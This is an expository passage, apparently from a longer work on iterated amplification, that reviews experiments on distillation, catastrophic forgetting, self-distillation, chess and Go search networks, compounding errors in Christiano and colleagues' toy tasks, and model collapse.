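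This is encouraging for iterated amplification, although the advantage may be weaker where each level of a problem needs a different operation. Training methods also matter. According to *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), adding a simple training objective let models carry out at least five times as many silent steps. The number of layers still sets a limit, but networks trained on answers alone seem to stop well short of it.

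### Training on a discussion

X normally sees only the composite's final answer. *MAGDi* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a student model gains from seeing more of what its teachers wrote. The teachers, GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2, answered each question and, if they disagreed, read each other's reasoning and tried again for up to three rounds. The student, Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on 1,000 records of these discussions for each of five tests in mathematics and common sense.

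| What the student trained on | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.2 |
| GPT-4's correct reasoning | 52.3 |
| Correct reasoning from all three models before they discussed | 53.8 |
| The above, plus correct reasoning from the discussion | 54.8 |
| The above, plus incorrect reasoning, marked as incorrect | 55.5 |
| The above, plus which response followed from which | 56.9 |

Each addition helped, but most of the improvement came from GPT-4 alone. Some of the rest may have come from the extra text that each round of discussion produces. The student remained far behind the three teachers, which together scored 79.2 per cent.

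The format of the record also mattered. Chen and colleagues taught the student which response followed from which by attaching a small network that received these links directly. They removed this network after training. When they instead joined the whole discussion into one long sequence of tokens, the average score over the five tests was 52.8 per cent, barely better than training on GPT-4 alone.

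This student writes out its reasoning, so examples of good reasoning are directly useful to it. The student that judged chatbot responses had to produce only a verdict, and the extra text didn't help it. Deng and colleagues' network falls between the two, because it needed the steps to learn but not to answer. A developer who doesn't know which case applies loses little by keeping the transcripts.

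Part of the benefit of a discussion may also come from averaging over answers, as in Yu and colleagues' vote. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which debate between models did not reliably beat asking one model repeatedly. A student model can learn the result of a vote without learning to hold a discussion. Chen and colleagues' student had not yet absorbed all the benefit of voting. On school mathematics, a vote over ten of its own answers raised its score from 52.3 to 67.4 per cent, so it could still have learned from its own votes in another round of training.

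### Chess without looking ahead

The student networks described so far trained on at most several hundred thousand problems. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on billions of examples from Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time. Stockfish examines many possible continuations before it evaluates a move. The researchers had it spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position from 10 million online games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

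The largest network, a transformer with 270 million weights, learned to predict these evaluations without looking ahead. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move (about 30 in a typical position) and plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

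The network was still much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. With that gap, the weaker player can expect about 9 points from 100 games. The network fully solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent. A chess master reviewing the network's games found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

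Two of the network's weaknesses come from information missing from its training data. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also has trouble converting winning positions into wins. When Stockfish found a forced win, the researchers recorded a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether the win took three moves or thirty. Training therefore didn't favour faster wins, and the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. In its online games, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked certain to win, so its rating against people partly reflects Stockfish's help.

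More layers didn't close the gap. In smaller networks with the same number of weights, accuracy on puzzles rose from 79.5 per cent with eight layers to 81.3 with 16, then fell to 79.5 with 32. Richer training data helped. A small network that learned the value of every legal move solved 83.3 per cent of puzzles, compared with 65.7 for one that learned only Stockfish's chosen move. Most of this difference seems to come from the number of examples, since each position supplies about 30 values but only one best move. A composite could similarly give X its estimates for several possible answers instead of only its preferred answer.

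Other networks play even better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level in a single pass. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognised a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break through, and found the only move that saved the game. Recognising a pattern like this can replace a lot of calculation. But search still helps. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, it raised an older Leela network's rating from 2418 to 2858. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, shows a similar gap between playing with and without search.

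### When to keep the steps

In these experiments, networks could learn to give direct answers when the slow method mostly clarified the question, combined independent judgements or averaged out mistakes. They had much more trouble with long chains of dependent steps, unless they saw the steps during training or wrote them out when answering. Chess falls in between, because recognising patterns can replace much, but not all, of the search.

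People can't make everything automatic either. Most people need paper to multiply two nine-digit numbers, however often they practise, whereas GPT-2 Small learned to do it without writing out any steps. But people can usually choose how to proceed. According to *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition* (2023), they switch to deliberate thought when they notice that an automatic response would be inadequate or risky. A network trained to answer every question directly has not learned when to work something out instead. Ruoss and colleagues had to write the rule for this themselves in their chess program.

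Developers using iterated amplification can similarly compare X's direct answers with the composite's on questions kept out of training, and mark the kinds of question on which X does worse. H would split those questions further instead of relying on X's direct answers. Splitting further takes more computing, because every extra level multiplies the number of calls to X. Yu and colleagues likewise suggest distilling the tasks that a model can learn to do directly and using slow reasoning only for the rest.

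## Experiments on networks: what later training erases

A network that has learned to answer directly can quickly lose much of that ability when developers train it on something else, whereas human skills fade mainly with disuse. Iterated amplification retrains X repeatedly, so each round could erase some of what X learned in earlier rounds.

### How learning one thing damages another

A network with only two weights could predict café bills by multiplying the number of teas by one weight and the number of slices of toast by the other, then adding the results. Suppose both weights start at zero, and the network first trains on the fact that a tea and a slice of toast together cost £4. Training raises the weights equally, to 2 each. The network then trains on the fact that a tea on its own costs £3. Only the tea weight affects this bill, so training raises it to 3 and leaves the toast weight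 at 2. The network now predicts £5 for a tea and a slice of toast, although it predicted the correct £4 before the second round of training.

The network can store both facts, since weights of 3 and 1 fit them both, and it would approach those weights if training alternated between the two bills. Training on the first bill again lowers the weights to 2.5 and 1.5. Training on the second again raises the tea weight to 3, and the error on tea and toast falls from £1 to 50p. Each further alternation halves that error. Catastrophic forgetting in large networks has the same basic cause. Several abilities depend on the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to suit only the current examples.

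In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this problem to explain why brains might need two learning systems. In their theory, now called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex builds up general knowledge slowly. The hippocampus replays what it has stored, so the cortex learns new experiences mixed in with old ones, like the café network with alternating bills. In one of their simulations, a network that had learned facts about birds and fish had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly. Training on penguins alone damaged its knowledge of the other animals. Mixing penguins in with the earlier examples took longer but did much less damage. The simulation shows that mixing helps a network, but it doesn't show that brains avoid forgetting this way.

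The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting is less of a problem in large language models. Developers train these models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to adjust different weights, and networks pretrained on a lot of data forget less than ones that start from random weights. In some studies the essay describes, the damage was worst near the output, so researchers could recover earlier abilities fairly easily by retraining the last layers. This resembles the savings that Ebbinghaus found in people. But H sees only X's answers, so knowledge that survives inside X doesn't help H until somebody retrains X to use it.

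### Staying close to the original model

Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argued that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting because it tends to change the model's behaviour only as much as the new task requires. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by three valid methods, which it uses in 20, 10 and 10 per cent of its attempts, and fails in the other 60 per cent. Reinforcement learning rewards any success, so the model can reach 80 per cent success by doubling its use of each method. Training on a textbook may also bring the model to 80 per cent, but by using only the textbook's method, which is a larger change in its behaviour.

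Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It uses the same difference of logarithms as Thinking Machines Lab's score, but compares the new model with the old one and averages over the new model's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, doubling the probability of all three methods gives a divergence of 0.33 nats. If the textbook uses the second method and the model drops the other two, the divergence is 1.44 nats.

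Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and often all that developers have is a set of demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, looked for a way to learn from demonstrations with equally little forgetting. Their method is on-policy self-distillation, with an expert's demonstration c as the teacher's extra information. For a question x and the student's response y, training reduces the divergence of the student from the teacher, which is the average of

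log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c),

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y when it sees x. In practice, they got better results by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student.

This can limit forgetting only if the demonstration makes the teacher better without making it behave very differently from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both conditions on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had to choose the right call to a software tool. It was right 42 per cent of the time without a demonstration and 100 per cent with one. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests that it wasn't just copying. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning, meaning off-policy training on the demonstrations.

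They then trained one model on three skills in sequence. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on to the next. Under self-distillation, the model learned each new skill and kept the ones it had. Separate runs on one skill at a time show how much each method reduced the model's general ability. The last two columns give its average score on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions, which was 65.5 before training.

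| Skill trained | New skill, before | New skill, fine-tuning | New skill, self-distillation | General tests, fine-tuning | General tests, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The averages combine very different results for different abilities. After fine-tuning on science questions, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3, while its score on one common-sense test rose from 71.1 to 73.7.

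Zhu and colleagues got less consistent results. After training on tool use, self-distillation preserved more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning in three of four models. One of the three was the Llama model that had become worse at tool use. Its accuracy there fell from 52.6 to 35.1 per cent, while its average on the general tests stayed at 66.0. A model can keep its old abilities if it doesn't learn the new one, so a comparison of forgetting also has to measure how much each model learned. In the fourth model, self-distillation lowered the instruction-following score from 40.8 to 17.1, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 33.1.

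Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher feedback instead of an expert's demonstration. When the student's program fails, the teacher sees the error message or one of the student's own successful attempts at the same problem. They trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on programming and then tested it on other things, including creative writing and general knowledge:

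| Training | Programming (%) | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 |

The model learned the most and forgot the least with self-distillation. But all three methods caused some forgetting, and the best and worst differed by only one point. Even with fine-tuning, the model lost just 2.1 points, far less than in the experiments with expert demonstrations. One possible reason is that the training answers came from a copy of the model itself, so they were already close to what it would have written. X's training answers also come partly from copies of X, which might protect it in the same way.

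### When self-distillation erases more

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, put the method of Hübotter and colleagues through a longer sequence. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen reasoning model on mathematics, then science, then tool use, then programming, and ran the same ten tests after each stage. In one version the teacher kept the original weights throughout. In another, the teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's at every update. The table gives the average score on the ten tests:

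| After training on | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation, fixed teacher | Self-distillation, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | under 0.1 |
| Programming | 69.9 | 52.6 | under 0.1 |

With the fixed teacher, the model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7 to 56.4 in the first stage, compared with 44.7 under reinforcement learning. By the end, that score had fallen to 34.4, and accuracy at tool use had dropped from 48.9 per cent before any training to 9.9 per cent.

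The model with the moving teacher ended up writing the same formatting command over and over. The mathematics and science stages had required this command around every final answer, but the tool-use stage did not. Wang and colleagues attribute the repetition to a feedback loop in which the student writes the command, the teacher gives it a high probability because it has absorbed the student's habits, and training then makes the student write it more often. Leaving a random three-quarters of the tokens out of training reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. With this change, the average after the third stage was 23.5.

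Even without a loop, a teacher that has seen one particular solution may favour its method and wording over others that work equally well, like the model that learned only the textbook's method. Wang and colleagues proved that such a teacher moves the student at least as far from the original model as the smallest change that gives the same success rate, and usually further. They conclude that the extra distance causes extra forgetting, but this relies on an assumption based on earlier experiments, such as those in "RL's Razor".

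In this comparison, self-distillation used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times that of reinforcement learning, and the larger adjustments could explain some of the damage. Wang and colleagues also did not test the version of self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used. Ordinary fine-tuning did even worse on a related Qwen model that started at 51.6, where the average after three stages was 71.8 with reinforcement learning, 11.6 with self-distillation and 0.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. So training on a model's own attempts doesn't prevent forgetting if the teacher that corrects those attempts moves the model too far from where it started.

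Wang and colleagues measured how similar each test was to the training data and found the largest losses on moderately similar tests. Self-distillation mostly improved performance on very similar tests and did little harm on very different ones. For example, after training on mathematics with the fixed teacher, accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 81.6 to 74.5 per cent. After training on science, which is less similar to the puzzles by this measure, it rose to 89.8 per cent. Their explanation is that moderately similar tasks share enough with the training data to be affected by the new training, but not enough to benefit from it. The questions in a decomposition are often related in this partial way. For instance, which transport design costs more and which is more useful are questions about the same designs, but practising one may not protect what X has learned about the other.

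### Which steps the training changes

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of when each method erases earlier learning. It treats reasoning as a walk through a network of points, where most moves are easy and a few are hard. In algebra, the easy moves might be different ways of rearranging an equation, and the hard move spotting which identity to use. A demonstration contains both kinds, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on every move, including the order in which the expert happened to rearrange the terms. The model then becomes less likely to rearrange them in other ways, which an earlier task may need.

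In the theory, self-distillation uses a hint that covers only the hard moves. Teacher and student then differ only at those moves, so training changes only the weights that control them. Uemura and Suzuki proved that under these conditions self-distillation can add new tasks without forgetting old ones, while ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite the old ones. However, any mistakes the model already makes on the easy moves remain, because training doesn't change those moves.

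The theory's conditions are strict. Each move must have its own weights, similar tasks must never need different hard moves from the same point, and the model must already have learned the easy moves well. In a real network, different moves share weights, as the two bills in the café do. Still, the theory may help explain why the experiments disagree. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the teacher had access to a complete solution and corrected the student's answers token by token, including the formatting, so it influenced far more than the hard moves.

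For iterated amplification, this suggests that the composite should correct only the wrong part of X's answer. The earlier scheme in which X drafts a page and H replaces the first claim that fails does this. A composite that rewrote the whole page in its own style would change X more and probably erase more.

### Rehearsal through the training questions

In the sequences above, each task disappears from the training data when the next one begins. Iterated amplification can avoid this by keeping the easier subquestions in the question distribution D. X then goes on practising σ² and σ⁴ while it learns σ¹⁶, alternating between old and new tasks as in the café bills example. Researchers call this rehearsal or replay. It usually requires a store of old examples, which becomes impractical as the tasks multiply, but the composite can work out new answers to old kinds of question without one. H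 can find σ² with two look-ups and no help from X, so even if X has forgotten σ², the answers it next trains on will be right.

Fresh answers also let X lose earlier mistakes. If the round 2 composite gave a wrong answer and the round 3 composite corrects it, X should forget the old answer. Rehearsing stored round 2 answers would preserve the mistake.

Leaving out the easier questions could also reduce accuracy on the harder ones, because the harder answers depend on X's answers to the easier questions. If developers drop σ⁴ from D to save computation and X's accuracy on it falls to 90 per cent, the composite's accuracy on σ⁸ falls to about 81 per cent, provided the mistakes are independent.

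How much rehearsal helps in iterated amplification is still unsettled. Christiano and colleagues mixed easier and harder questions, and X learned all five toy tasks, but they report no comparison with training that dropped the easier questions. In the closest test, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to repair the model that had forgotten so much after fine-tuning on science questions by training it further on general questions, with the original model as its teacher. Its average on the general tests rose from 53.4 to 60.2, recovering just over half of the drop from 65.5, and its accuracy on the science questions hardly changed. So later practice can restore a good part of what a model has lost without undoing the new skill.

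Rehearsal protects only the abilities that D exercises. If X starts as a general language model, it has many abilities that nobody thinks to cover in the training questions. A designer who wanted X to answer science questions might not include any that test instruction following, the ability that declined most in the science experiment.

The same problem affects how developers measure progress. In the formula x′ − x, both scores have to cover old questions as well as new ones. Suppose a quarter of the questions are new, and a round of training raises X's score by 12 points on those and lowers it by 5 on the rest. Its overall score falls by 0.75 points, but developers who tested only the new questions would see a 12-point gain.

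How often the composite changes may also matter. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training became unstable when the current student was its own teacher. A slowly moving average worked better, similar to the average of recent versions of X that Christiano and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues got their best result by replacing the teacher with the current student every ten updates. After training on mathematics, this gave an average of 72.9 on five tests, compared with 71.9 for a teacher that never changed and 65.3 for one that moved 5 per cent at every update. They report this for only one subject. If it also holds over many rounds, developers could keep the copies of X fixed during each round and replace them all at the end.

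### Keeping old versions and the slow method

Developers can save a copy of X's weights, called a checkpoint, before each round, whereas people can't keep a copy of their brain from before they learned something. If the new X is worse at questions about σ², H can send those questions to an earlier checkpoint, which will answer exactly as well as it did before. The studies above didn't test this approach over many rounds, and it would need regular tests to show which version to use for which questions.

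Experiments show that a model's old weights can help restore skills it lost in later training. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights of their original model with those of the version trained on mathematics. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions, which had fallen from 62.9 to 58.7 per cent, recovered to 62.3. The score on logic puzzles, which had fallen from 81.6 to 74.5, recovered only to 76.4. Averaging also lost some of the new skill, as the score on competition mathematics fell from 56.4 to 51.7.

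The slow method of answering a question needs H or H′ to split the question and copies of X to answer the parts. During later training, X may lose the ability to answer the parts, even if H′ still splits questions well. To be able to repeat the slow method from round 5, developers should save H′ and X from that round together, because H′ learned to work with the replies X was giving at the time. The stored transcripts can't answer a new question, but if X's direct answer to an old question changes, H can look through the recorded subanswers for the step that disagrees with the new answer.

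Developers can save a copy of a network before further training and return to it if the network loses the slow method, but a skilled person who loses that method through disuse has no saved copy.

A language model may also have a slow method of its own, reasoning in writing, and training on final answers can damage it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long chains of thought, on medical answers without reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. Self-distillation on the same data shortened responses only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent. Self-distillation may not be a dependable remedy, however, since Kaur and colleagues found that it made reasoning models worse at competition mathematics.

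X also trains on final answers, so distillation could weaken its written reasoning even on questions where its direct answers are poor. Developers could keep a checkpoint from before distillation and use it when they want written reasoning on those questions.

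## Complete training loops, with and without an outside check

Keeping old versions of X helps only if somebody can tell which version is right. H can resolve a disagreement between two checkpoints about σ² with two look-ups. H has no such test when they disagree about which transport design would be more useful, and both may have learned the same mistake from earlier composites. A chess player with a bad habit, by contrast, loses games because of it. Some training loops for networks include this kind of correction, and we can use them as a standard for judging the loops that don't.

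### Search in Hex and Go

In Expert Iteration, a network trains on moves that a search program chose, then guides the next search. *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, a blog post by the method's developers, compares this to a chess player who studies positions slowly at home. This study improves the player's quick decisions in blitz games, and better intuitions then suggest better moves to study.

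Anthony and colleagues measured both halves of this loop in Hex. A network that had learned from plain search won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead, so distillation had lost almost no playing strength. The next round of amplification, a search guided by the network, beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games. The final player won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009.

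The search can overrule the network that guides it. When it considers move a in position s, it adds a bonus to the move's score:

w · π̂(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1),

where π̂(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the move, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and w is a fixed weight. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.4, the bonus starts at 0.4w. After 99 tries it is only 0.004w, and the score depends almost entirely on how the tries turned out. So the network's opinion mostly affects where the search looks first.

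AlphaGo Zero uses a similar loop for Go on a much larger scale. DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, writes that the program "becomes its own teacher", although the rules of Go decide who wins each game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the result reaches the network. For every position, the network outputs a list p of probabilities for the possible moves and a score v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A search of 1,600 simulations then produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, z is 1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

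(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the training loss pulls the network's score towards the actual result. If the network scored a position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, scored as −1, this term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the last term keeps the weights small.

The result therefore corrects v directly but p only indirectly. The search relies on v to evaluate positions, so a bad estimate can lead it to bad moves, which p then learns to copy. But those moves tend to lose games, the losses correct v, and the next search chooses better moves. After ten hours of training, for example, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move. By 47 hours, it most often played a different one that human professionals also commonly play.

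Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to copy the moves of human experts. It predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This should worry developers of iterated amplification, who can often measure only how closely X matches the composite.

### What the network leaves to the search

After AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days and played 29 million games, Silver and colleagues compared it with earlier programs and with its own network choosing moves without search. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

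| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network alone is rated 2,130 points below the same network with search. If the rating scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000. Part of the gap comes from the test conditions, since the search had five seconds per move in this comparison but only about 0.4 seconds when it generated the network's training data. Distillation lost much of the search's strength but kept enough to put the network alone within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had beaten a champion and ran its own search on 176 graphics processors.

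A gap of this size didn't stop the loop from improving. Each round needs only a slightly better network than the last, because the next search starts from there. In Hex, the gap reopened immediately. The network had caught up with plain search, but guided search had a 97 per cent win rate, which put it about 600 Elo points ahead.

The program learned ladders late, though human beginners learn them early. A ladder is a sequence of forced captures that can run across the board. Silver and colleagues call the late learning surprising, but it fits the trouble networks have with long chains of dependent steps. A person can follow a ladder one move at a time, whereas a network without search has to judge it in a single pass.

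Training also progressed without the catastrophic forgetting that the researchers had expected from earlier work. Self-play may help prevent forgetting, because the program practices opening, fighting and finishing in almost every game.

### Five tasks with true answers at the bottom

Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and Expert Iteration is that theirs has no external objective. In their 2018 experiments, they tested whether a loop could still learn without a reward or a final result. They used five tasks, with a hand-written program as H.

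| Task | What X receives | Example question | What H can look up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | A shuffle of 64 items | Where is x after 45 shuffles? | Where one shuffle sends x | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | 64 variables, many defined from two earlier ones | What is the value of x? | The definition of x, and the result of combining two values | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sums | A number for each six-bit string | What is the total for strings matching 0\*\*1\*\*? | The number for one string | 10,000 |
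| Labelled trees | 64 points in eight trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in x's tree? | A random neighbour of x, and x's own label if it has one | 20,000 |
| Shortest route | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | A random neighbour of x, and whether a link exists | 24,000 |

To answer the wildcard question, H replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, asks X for the totals for 00\*1\*\* and 01\*1\*\*, and adds them. Each of those questions splits the same way until no stars remain, and H can then look up the number.

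Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised training on the correct answers. It solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because the composite had to work out every target first.

Both methods began with problems of size 8 and worked up to size 64. In the amplification runs, the size increased whenever X matched at least 85 per cent of the composite's answers. This decision also depended on the composite's answers, so X could have reached 85 per cent by copying wrong ones. Christiano and colleagues did leave out the questions on which the composite returned a question mark, because X could easily have learned to predict the question marks without learning the task.

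Christiano and colleagues call the look-ups in the table primitive questions. H always gets the correct answer to them immediately, without consulting X. Because H never sees the whole problem, these look-ups are the composite's only source of information about a new shuffle or a new set of links. So although the loop had no reward, every answer in it ultimately depended on correct look-ups.

H, a program, answered between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task, while supervised training needed tens of millions of examples. But that total includes only the times H showed how to split a question or combine the replies. H′ then took over, and it must also have received true answers to primitive questions, or it couldn't have answered anything about new problems. The method therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed of how to decompose a question, but it still relied on more than a few thousand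 facts.

### Why the loop stayed correct

True look-ups are enough to keep the whole loop correct if H's method is right and X learns accurately. H can work out σ² and σ³ from look-ups alone, and the composite's accuracy on these quickly reached 100 per cent. Once X has learned them, H can use X's replies to get σ⁴ to σ⁷ right, then σ⁸ to σ¹⁵, and so on. Nobody has to check the answer for σ⁴⁵, because each step leading to it is correct.

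This reasoning fails if H's method is wrong. Suppose the program omitted the final look-up that odd powers need. To compute σ⁴⁵(x), it would apply σ²² twice and stop. It would make the same mistake at 11 and 5, so its answer would be σ³²(x). X could learn to match these wrong answers perfectly, and every copy would give the same ones, even though all the look-ups were correct.

H could catch the mistake by comparing two ways of getting the same answer. The faulty program also gives σ³²(x) when asked for σ⁴⁴(x). One more look-up should turn its answer for σ⁴⁴(x) into its answer for σ⁴⁵(x), but here the two would usually differ. So a check inside the loop can find a systematic error when the two methods use different facts, though asking several copies the same question would not have found this one.

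The shortest-route program introduces new possibilities in another way. When H compares two proposals for the first point on a route, the second comes from X half the time and is a random neighbour the other half. Suppose x has two neighbours, and X always proposes the one on the longer route. The second proposal will be the better neighbour a quarter of the time, and H will return it if it is closer to the destination according to X's distances.

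If those distances are right, and X learns to give each answer as often as it appeared in training, X proposes the better neighbour 25 per cent of the time after one round. With two proposals to compare, that share rises to 53, 77 and then 92 per cent in the next three rounds. Without the random neighbour, the share would stay at zero. Similarly, passive agents in the Atari experiments did better when the record contained more random actions. But the correction depends on the distances, which also come from X. H can verify a distance only when a single link connects the two points.

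### How errors multiply from one level to the next

Even with true look-ups and a correct H, a copying error of 1 per cent at every level can leave X wrong on up to 31 per cent of questions about σ⁴⁵. X reaches that limit only if no two mistakes fall on the same problem. Suppose instead that the mistakes are independent and none of them cancel out. If each answer needs two correct subanswers from the level below, X's accuracy at level d is

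a₁ = 0.99, and a_{d+1} = 0.99 × a_d²,

which works out as 0.99 raised to the power 2ᵈ − 1. The exponent counts every answer in the tree that X has to have learned correctly. For five levels, it is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31.

| Levels | Accuracy if X copies 99% correctly | Accuracy if X copies 99.9% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 98.5% |
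| 5 | 73.2% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 35.9% |

The independence assumption matters a good deal. If X instead misreads one shuffle in a hundred and gets every question about it wrong, accuracy remains 99 per cent at every level, because all the mistakes fall on the same shuffles. Real networks are probably somewhere in between.

The shuffling task has five levels, from squares and cubes up to powers between 32 and 63. In Christiano and colleagues' curves, accuracy falls from each level to the next, as the calculation predicts, and also drops each time the problems get larger.

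However, the calculation assumes a fixed copying error, and in the experiment the error could shrink. If copying accuracy stayed at 85 per cent, the agreement needed for moving on to larger problems, the formula would give less than 1 per cent accuracy at the fifth level. X could hardly have learned the task with so many errors, so it must have copied more accurately than 85 per cent or made many of its mistakes on the same problems. As X improves on squares, the composite's answers for fourth powers improve too, and so, in turn, do the answers at higher levels. This works only while all the levels stay in training together.

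H can also reduce the errors by asking for each subanswer three times and taking the majority. If each attempt fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three fail in only about 0.03 per cent of cases. With a vote on every subanswer, X's error rate would stay just under 1.1 per cent after any number of levels, with most of the errors coming from X's own copying. This would take six calls to X for each answer instead of two. But identical copies given the same question tend to make the same mistake, so independent attempts are hard to arrange. H would do better to vary the route, for example by reaching σ⁴⁵ through σ²⁰ and σ²⁵ as well as through σ²².

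### Adding mistakes on purpose

In a small follow-up experiment, a researcher tested the effect of an unreliable overseer by adapting the original code and deliberately adding errors to the composite. The experiment used a tiny network and easy versions of the tasks. The averaged copy of X that the composite consults became more reliable than the composite that was teaching it. The other results either confirmed what the researcher already understood or were unusable because of mistakes in the experiments, so this is weak evidence.

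It is still plausible, since random errors also largely cancelled out when Yu and colleagues' student learned to join last letters. Christiano and colleagues saw the opposite, but their composite's mistakes came from X and so probably followed patterns that X could learn.

A network that averages out the composite's random mistakes starts the next level with fewer errors than the composite made. Distillation then removes some of the errors that amplification adds, leaving fewer to compound. It can't remove a mistake the composite makes every time, such as the forgotten look-up.

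### Training on a model's own output

Some loops have even less of an outside check than the 2018 experiments did. In the simplest loop, a model generates text, the next model trains on that text alone, and the process repeats. Such a loop can lose knowledge even when no individual text contains a mistake.

Suppose a model has learned from 100 reviews of transport plans, two of which warn that a tunnel could flood. It writes 100 new reviews, each with a 2 per cent chance of including the warning. There is a 13 per cent chance that none of them does. The next model trains only on these new reviews, so if the warning is missing, it never comes back. Otherwise, its frequency drifts at random in every round until all the reviews contain it or none do. Overall, the chance that the warning eventually vanishes is 98 per cent.

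Researchers call this kind of loss "model collapse." The model loses rare content first, which is a problem for a system meant to find unlikely but serious risks.

Keeping the original reviews and adding each new batch to them prevents the worst of this. The two warnings about flooding stay in the training data. Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its random variation matters less. In this example, the typical drift in the warning's frequency never exceeds about 1.1 percentage points, however many rounds follow. That limit doesn't hold if each batch replaces the last.

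These figures assume that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, which real networks don't. Iterated amplification also does more than repeat X's output, since H can ask what would happen to the tunnel in heavy rain and recover the warning. But this works only if somebody thinks to ask that question or the question distribution includes it. Stored records from outside the loop, such as accident reports, protect against a loss that nobody notices.

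### Training on a majority vote

A model can also try to correct itself by voting. *TTRL* (2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers the same question many times without being given the correct answer. Each attempt that matches the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. According to the paper, the trained model can do better than the majority vote used to train it, and comes close to a model trained on the same questions with correct answers.

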